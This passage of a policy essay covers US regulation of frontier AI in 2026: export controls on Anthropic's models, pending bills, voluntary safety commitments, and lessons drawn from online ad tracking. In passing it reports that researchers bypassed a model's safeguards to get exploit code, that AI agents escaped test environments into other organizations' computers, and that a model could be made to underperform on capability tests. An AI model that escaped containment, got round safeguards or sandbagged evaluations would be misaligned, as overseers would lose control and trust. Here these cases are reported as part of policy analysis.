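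On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

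Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including one of its own small, older ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion. But according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the danger, so nobody outside could compare the two accounts.

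When OpenAI was about to release its own new model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group. On June 26 it opened the model to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it didn't want this to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

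The day OpenAI began its preview, Commerce let some trusted American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

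### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events together created a licensing system in practice, though no single step did. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company would find it hard to treat a White House request as optional.

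That seems right, although OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government before the letter to Anthropic and might have accepted a staged release anyway. Such a system still lacks several things a licensing law would normally provide, starting with a clear legal basis.

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or reveals it to a foreigner in the United States. Commerce based its letter on one provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners everywhere, whatever they were doing, a reach that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

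It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer types a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or source code. Since 2009, Commerce had issued three opinions treating remote use of software as outside its rules. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access.

The government's best reply is that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. People can also, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, but the rules don't treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

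Companies also don't know the criteria. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. The framework does leave out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

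Some secrecy makes sense, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them too. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability that concern it, the deadlines for a decision and the steps a company can take after a refusal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using any threshold, published or classified, only as a first screen, followed by further tests, and giving an authority the power to update the criteria.

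Finally, a company that disagrees has no clear way to appeal. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued over the letter on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

The lack of an appeal matters more because the Defense Department had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that people could not tell whether safety or hostility had motivated the letter. Conner concedes that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Clear criteria would have helped the government too, since it could have shown that it was applying them fairly.

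Despite its faults, this intervention was much faster than anything regulators achieved with online tracking. Commerce acted three days after the release, and the models were offline that night. This speed was possible because one company ran both models on servers it controlled. Like the pressure on DoubleClick in 2000, the letter worked quickly but set no rule for later cases.

The June controls also complicate the claim that a rule works if it binds and can be revised. They met both conditions, but officials imposed them with one letter and removed them with two more, without any public process. The FTC could also revise the children's privacy rule, but it had to propose changes publicly and stay within a statute. Without such limits, companies can't plan and the public can't check whether officials are treating rivals alike.

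Waiting therefore left officials without a law designed for the danger when it seemed urgent, and they had to improvise with export controls. This drawback of waiting is less clear in the advertising cases. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process written into law.

### What Congress is considering

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House. By early December there were three serious proposals for frontier models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

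Anthropic has written its own proposal. Politico published the confidential text in October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws because it was not precise enough.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government can stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent organizations | If it finds the model dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
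| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Before release, because each advanced model needs approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's text of October | Evaluators who need no license | After showing a court that a catastrophe is imminent | Some would fall |

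These bills differ in their defaults, much as opt-in and opt-out rules for tracking do. Under the MONITOR Act, a company has to wait until the government agrees, while under Anthropic's text it can go ahead unless the government persuades a judge. Anthropic's approach gives companies the strongest protection against arbitrary decisions, but officials would have to prove that a disaster is coming, and Collingridge thought people usually lack that knowledge at such an early stage. A better arrangement might let officials stop a model briefly on weaker evidence and make them justify a longer ban in court.

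The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government-written standards and would make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. It would also let the department's AI testing center make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but they object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

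That is a long time in AI, but Europe set an early date for its high-risk rules and then had to postpone it because the technical standards weren't ready. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, while the slower rules are being prepared.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

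### Are company safety policies self-regulation all over again?

Until Congress acts, much of the detail about how developers handle severe risks comes from their own policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. A typical policy names some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them. If a model reaches a certain level of one of these abilities, the company promises to add particular safeguards before going further.

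Schiff (2026), the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, sees a familiar mistake and writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves over the past decade and "failed on social media". The advertising networks' principles of 2000 are a closer parallel to the AI companies' voluntary commitments, because in both cases the companies chose the rules, mostly judged their own compliance and could change the text when it became inconvenient. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

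The newest federal arrangement is voluntary as well. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. A description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding.

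Outside auditors would be better than companies assessing themselves. But the advertising networks had an outside overseer, TRUSTe, which became less open about complaints over time. An auditor that a company picks and pays may be similarly reluctant to embarrass it. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September to make audits mandatory and independent, arguing that voluntary transparency would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

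The biggest difference from the advertising networks' principles is that the law now requires some of these policies. The networks could quit their association, and most did, but a large developer covered by SB 53 must publish and follow a safety policy that addresses a list of subjects. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. European law goes further by letting the AI Office examine whether a developer's measures are good enough.

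The California law still leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer can also weaken its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to do so quietly. A penalty of $1 million is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so the law probably depends more on publicity than on fines.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports a growing consensus on making developers publish their safety policies. Companies can easily accept such a rule because it mostly requires what the leading ones already do. It will constrain them more when competition gives them a reason to do less. If the bills in Congress stall, the White House accord may weaken as the advertising networks' association did after 2001, but the duties in SB 53 will stay in force unless California repeals or Congress overrides them.

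## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Senator Schiff's complaint about social media is common in Congress. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before its threats became real, according to Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. Speaking later about children and chatbots, Senator Maria Cantwell said "we cannot make the same mistake now", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*.

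Both senators were talking about social media in general, not tracking. But behavioral ads paid for the big platforms, and Congress's failure to pass a privacy law is part of the history of both social media and tracking.

### The case for acting early this time

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024) that advertising became the web's business model more or less by accident, because websites had no easy way to charge a few cents for a page. Advertisers wanted ads that suited each person, so platforms collected ever more data. Users couldn't leave without losing their friends and posts. A few companies then grew rich enough to block laws they disliked.

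Schneier and Sanders expect AI companies to follow the same path because they face the same incentives. The more a digital assistant knows about someone's life, the more useful it is and the harder it is to give up. People have learned to scroll past ads in search results, but they may not be able to tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because its maker paid. The essay's remedies include disclosure of training data, limits on advertising in AI products, stronger antitrust enforcement and AI systems built by governments. A later essay, *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025), adds that people should be able to take what one assistant has learned about them to a competitor.

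The argument about incentives has held up well, because ads arrived in ChatGPT within two years. Schneier and Sanders are less convincing when they say that this time "we know it's all coming". The engineers who wrote the 1997 cookie standard also knew what was coming but lacked the power to do anything about it, and better foresight about AI won't provide that power.

### Why others distrust the lesson

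In *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, doubts that early rules would have produced a better internet, because people don't agree on what a better internet is. They disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less, and whether avoiding targeted ads is worth a subscription fee. ITIF also points out that Congress is still deadlocked over how a privacy law should work, including whether it should require opt-in consent, and doubts that lawmakers could have settled this 20 years ago, when they knew less.

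This argument is convincing about content moderation but less so about tracking. The FTC gave Congress a specific proposal in 2000, ITIF itself thinks Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago, and waiting has not ended the disagreement.

In Compass Lexecon's *AI: A chance for early regulation to avoid the mistakes of the past?* (2026), a group of competition economists argues that regulators may have done too little in the first generation of digital markets, but that this experience can't show what happens when they do too much too soon. The advertising record has this gap, since it consists mostly of weak rules and weakly enforced ones. The economists want authorities to study AI markets before acting. They also think that if one company comes to dominate, regulators could still make it open its products to competitors. The 2026 judgment against Google partly supports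 this last point, since the judge ordered Google's ad exchange to work with other companies' ad servers. But the order came 19 years after Google agreed to buy DoubleClick.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, set out his case for waiting in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he argues that waiting is dangerous only if three things are all true:

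1. AI models will jump from causing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will control those models properly, for example because a developer is careless or releases them for anyone to download.
3. Governments will do nothing while this happens, over perhaps six to 18 months.

Ball found the first belief the most plausible and the last one hard to accept. During the pandemic, governments had taken radical control of daily life within weeks, and a federal government that felt threatened by AI could use powers it already had.

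The export controls of June 2026 support Ball on that point, but they also show that a government without a suitable law can act quickly but badly. Ball expected evidence of danger to lead to a better, more precise law, but Congress still hasn't passed one. He also expected developers to keep closed models in check by monitoring how customers used them, but the agents that got into other organizations' computers that summer were running in the developers' own tests.

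Ball backed SB 53 in 2025, after newer models that reason through a problem before answering had impressed him, but he worries that "regulation invites path dependency", as he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Open models, which anyone can download, might keep a handful of companies from gaining enormous power, and early rules that discouraged them would then do lasting damage. Or open models might turn out to be terrible. Ball admits that he doesn't know, and he thinks lawmakers should take only small steps until somebody does. The GDPR gives his worry some support, because websites that dropped vendors nearly always kept Google, although most of that effect faded within seven months.

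Leicht doubts that lawmakers can wait for a clear sign of where AI is heading. Where companies put their computing power is weak evidence, because the same chips serve almost any kind of AI. Lost jobs and accidents would be better evidence, but they might come too late, because a new method can raise a model's abilities overnight. This is Collingridge's dilemma with much less time between "too early to know" and "too late to change". Leicht concludes that nobody knows enough to write a comprehensive law, but he opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws because governments might need to act at any point.

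### Building the capacity to regulate first

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose a way around this. They want governments to avoid detailed restrictions for now, while spending heavily on the people, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years.
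- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how to manage them.
- Governments will end up overseeing them in some way, because of their military uses.
- Building competent institutions takes years.

If all four are right, a government that waits until the danger is obvious to start hiring experts will be too late. Winter and Bullock would begin with reports to government, published safety policies and protection for whistleblowers, and then add audits. The early steps would take little work. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

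Winter and Bullock think America's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better than its attempts to plan ahead. Their example of bad planning is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The history of online tracking supports their own proposal better than it supports their praise of the hands-off years, because the FTC learned a lot in those years that it had no power to act on.

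Bullock concedes that a libertarian might see the plan as giving the government power and hoping it doesn't invent problems to justify using it. That is a fair worry after the June export controls. The FTC's experience points to the opposite worry, that an agency will spend years studying problems and never get the power to address them.

### How frontier AI differs from tracking

Online tracking harmed people gradually. Each year of delay let companies build more profiles, but lawmakers could still change the rules afterwards. Some AI risks, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic, might cause harm too severe to correct later. The lesson that revision matters more than timing is therefore limited, because a government can learn from a mistake only if society survives it largely intact. For the same reason, Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions applies to developers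 as well as lawmakers, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

In the earlier decision model, the greater the possible harm from waiting, the lower the probability needed to justify a rule. The model favored a rule when the chance *p* that a practice needs one exceeded *C* / (*C* + *H* + *D*), where *C* is the cost of a mistaken rule, *H* the harm of waiting and *D* the added cost of later change. With *C* at 10 and *H* and *D* at 5 each, that threshold was 0.50. If *H* is 95 instead, it falls to 10/110, or about 0.09.

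However, *C* may be enormous too. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing the pollution from other fuels. Slowing AI could delay medical treatments, or systems that would have prevented a disaster. If *C* is 100, the threshold goes back up to 0.50, so the possibility of a catastrophe doesn't justify every early rule.

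But *C* is the cost of a particular rule, and some rules are far cheaper than others. A cheap rule usually prevents less harm, which the model can include. If a rule prevents only a share *f* of the harm and the later cost of change, the threshold becomes:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *f* × (*H* + *D*))

With *H* at 95 and *D* at 5, three invented examples look like this:

| Early rule | *C* | *f* | Act early if *p* is above |
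|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule that costs little if mistaken | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Strict rule that costs a lot if mistaken | 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Reporting duty that prevents a tenth of the harm | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Someone who fears strict regulation can therefore still support an early reporting duty, which is roughly Ball's position.

Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to regulate. Tracking involved thousands of advertising companies and millions of websites, while the Biden-era reporting rule would have covered about five developers. Economists at Compass Lexecon say that the supply of AI chips and other hardware is also concentrated, though AI software markets are not. Regulators therefore have control points that they mostly lacked with tracking. These may not last, because capable models are getting cheaper to train and open models spread beyond their developers.

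Outsiders can see much less of AI development, however, than they could of online advertising. Researchers counted trackers by visiting websites with their own software, without asking anyone's permission. They can study a finished AI product in a similar way. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), for example, analyzes who sees ads on ChatGPT. But a new model's dangerous abilities, its security and its behavior in testing are visible mainly to its developer. The public knows that agents escaped from test environments because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed it. The FTC later subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Rules that produce information are therefore more useful for AI than they were for advertising.

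Speed makes both kinds of lock-in worse, because practices spread faster and rules go out of date sooner. China's internet regulator issued rules on synthetic media on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats this as a warning about trying to be first, since the rules were inadequate for what followed. But the regulator had new rules for generative AI in force by mid-August 2023. The early mistake lasted less than nine months because the same agency could correct it, although a Chinese agency faces fewer checks than a democracy should want.

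National security mattered little in the debate over regulating cookies. With frontier AI, it makes governments less likely to ignore the technology, but it also gives them a reason to keep their rules secret, as the United States has done with its testing framework. It also makes any rule that might slow a country's own developers politically harder to pass. ITIF warns that premature regulation would badly hurt the United States while it is losing ground to China. That is a serious argument against a broad licensing system, but a weak one against requiring a report every few months.

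### The practices that are settling now

Some of today's AI practices would be easy to change later. Companies mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, sometimes after giving the government early access. They also choose their own outside testers, and what they must report after an incident differs from one law to another. These are procedures at a small number of companies, so a law could rewrite them in a year or two, though the companies would probably resist more once they were used to choosing their own testers.

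Training data is harder to regulate late, because developers can't easily remove personal data from a finished model. If Europe lets developers train on personal data unless people opt out, as its governments now propose, later lawmakers could require opt-in consent for future models, but existing models would already contain most of the data.

The technical standards for AI agents get less attention but may matter as much. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to connect to other software and data, in late 2024, and major AI providers adopted it within a year. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, report that the protocol now belongs to a foundation whose governing board consists of platform companies and has no formal seat for users or public-interest groups.

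They worry about this because of what happened to ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of the tools that Chrome offers to browser extensions. The new tools limit how many filtering rules an extension can use and no longer let it decide whether to block each request as it happens. Google gave security and speed as its reasons and didn't ban any ad blocker, but the blockers could do less. A company that sells ads had limited what people could block by changing the design of its software.

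The companies that matter will follow the agent protocol because they control it, but users have little say in what it allows. The 1997 cookie standard had the opposite problem, since anyone could help write it but the companies that mattered ignored it. Gamba and colleagues think the agent protocol's design is still new enough to change.

Advertising in chatbots is becoming established fastest. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ads had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by the end of August, nearly four times what advertisers spent online in 1996. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

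Chatbot advertising uses some familiar tools. OpenAI gives advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code for their own websites that helps show what people do after seeing an ad. It does part of what the network's picture did on the shoe shop's page. OpenAI says that it doesn't share people's conversations with advertisers and that ads don't influence the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI has made personalized ads in ChatGPT opt-in. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the topic of the current conversation determines the ad unless the user agrees to more. With consent, OpenAI can also use past chats, the chatbot's memory and data from advertisers, according to Digiday. OpenAI was less cautious about its own marketing. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* describes a setting that lets the company send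 identifiers such as email addresses to advertising platforms to check whether ads for its own products worked. The setting was on by default in both free accounts that WIRED tested.

Europe allows a comparison of late and early regulation, because the GDPR came after web tracking was established but before chatbot ads existed. Meta took almost five and a half years to ask Europeans for consent to behavioral ads. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* reports that OpenAI based its European ads on consent from the start. Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU* reports that OpenAI's pixel has a consent tool for the EU that American law doesn't require.

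This is good evidence that companies comply more readily with a rule that existed before their product, although OpenAI could also learn from the cases Meta had lost and fall back on subscriptions. The hardest part will come when OpenAI introduces personalized ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where its help page said they would not be available at first, according to PPC Land. The design of the consent question will then matter as much as it did on cookie banners.

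### Which rules are worth adopting early?

Requiring AI developers to report to an agency would avoid a weakness of online privacy notices, which did little for people because they relied on them to read legal text and protect themselves. Agency staff are employed to read such reports and can act on them if they have the power. Adopting this requirement early would give regulators several years of comparable records and some practice in handling confidential information.

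If a law defines reportable incidents too narrowly, such as only those that injure someone, companies may never build a habit of reporting near misses. An agency should be able to widen the definition, as the FTC did for children's data. Reporting also works better at the national level. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026) treats the costs of a regulatory patchwork as the main lesson of earlier digital policy, and Winter and Bullock doubt that most states could handle sensitive reports securely. The state duties are still better than none until there is a federal system.

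**Outside evaluation.** Once developers are used to letting outsiders test unreleased models, it will be harder for them to stop. Lawmakers should avoid locking in an arrangement like TRUSTe's, where the evaluator depends on the companies it checks. An audit industry could also come to depend on a particular checklist, much as a market grew up around consent banners. An agency could approve the evaluators, drop those that perform badly and update the tests every year. The American air quality reviews suggest keeping the scientific judgment separate from the decision about what to do.

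**Compute and capability triggers** determine which models a rule covers, and a fixed number goes out of date, as SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have. Months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but Winter and Bullock are right that a legislature could not have kept up. They would let an agency define which models count.

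The agency may need to change what the rule covers and what triggers it, as well as the compute threshold. The AI Act regulates models, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. Ball would regulate companies instead. A trigger based on what a model can do would match the risk more closely than one based on compute, but Leicht warns that a developer could make a model do badly on the test to avoid the rule. A compute threshold is still a reasonable first filter if officials can revise it.

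Licensing, which would require approval for every advanced model, has the largest *C*. It could protect the companies that can afford the process, and officials could use it against a company they dislike. Only the possibility of a sudden catastrophe could justify a *C* that large. The advertising record can't, because no tracking rule required prior approval.

A power to pause a release briefly, with a court deciding on anything longer, is easier to defend. Officials have already shown they will stop a release without such a law, so passing one early would mainly add criteria and an appeal. An expiry date would suit this power better than it would suit most rules, because companies don't have to rebuild their business around a brief pause. Congress would also have to examine how officials had used the power before renewing it.

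**Liability.** Courts can apply a general duty of care without predicting how a technology will develop. That duty did little about online tracking, because each person lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. It is better suited to a large accident with identifiable victims, but a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Bullock mentions legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to address this through compulsory insurance, punitive damages and liability without proof of fault for certain harms. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators included a duty of care for AI companies.

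Lawmakers should avoid giving AI developers legal immunity early on. Sanders and Schneier point out that American laws from the 1990s still largely shield social media companies from responsibility for what happens on their services. An early rule that favors an industry can be as hard to undo as one that burdens it, because the industry will defend the favorable rule. If Congress offers developers this protection in exchange for safety duties, the protection should have an end date.

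The history of online advertising provides its clearest evidence against rules based on user consent, and such rules have almost no bearing on catastrophic risk from AI. A person who clicks "I agree" can't consent on behalf of everyone a dangerous model might harm. Consent makes more sense for ads in chatbots, because one company runs the whole service and can ask once and remember the answer, which millions of separate websites could not do. Lawmakers should still specify how the company asks, including that refusing takes no more clicks than agreeing. It would be better to ban paid recommendations disguised as honest answers, since people can't make a useful choice about something they can't detect.

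Children need separate treatment. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee has approved, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, according to Senator Blumenthal's office. Any such ban depends on knowing users' ages, which was a weak point of the 1998 children's law, and Congress may be about to repeat the problem. A new law could let the FTC decide how companies must check ages and change the method when children find a way around it.
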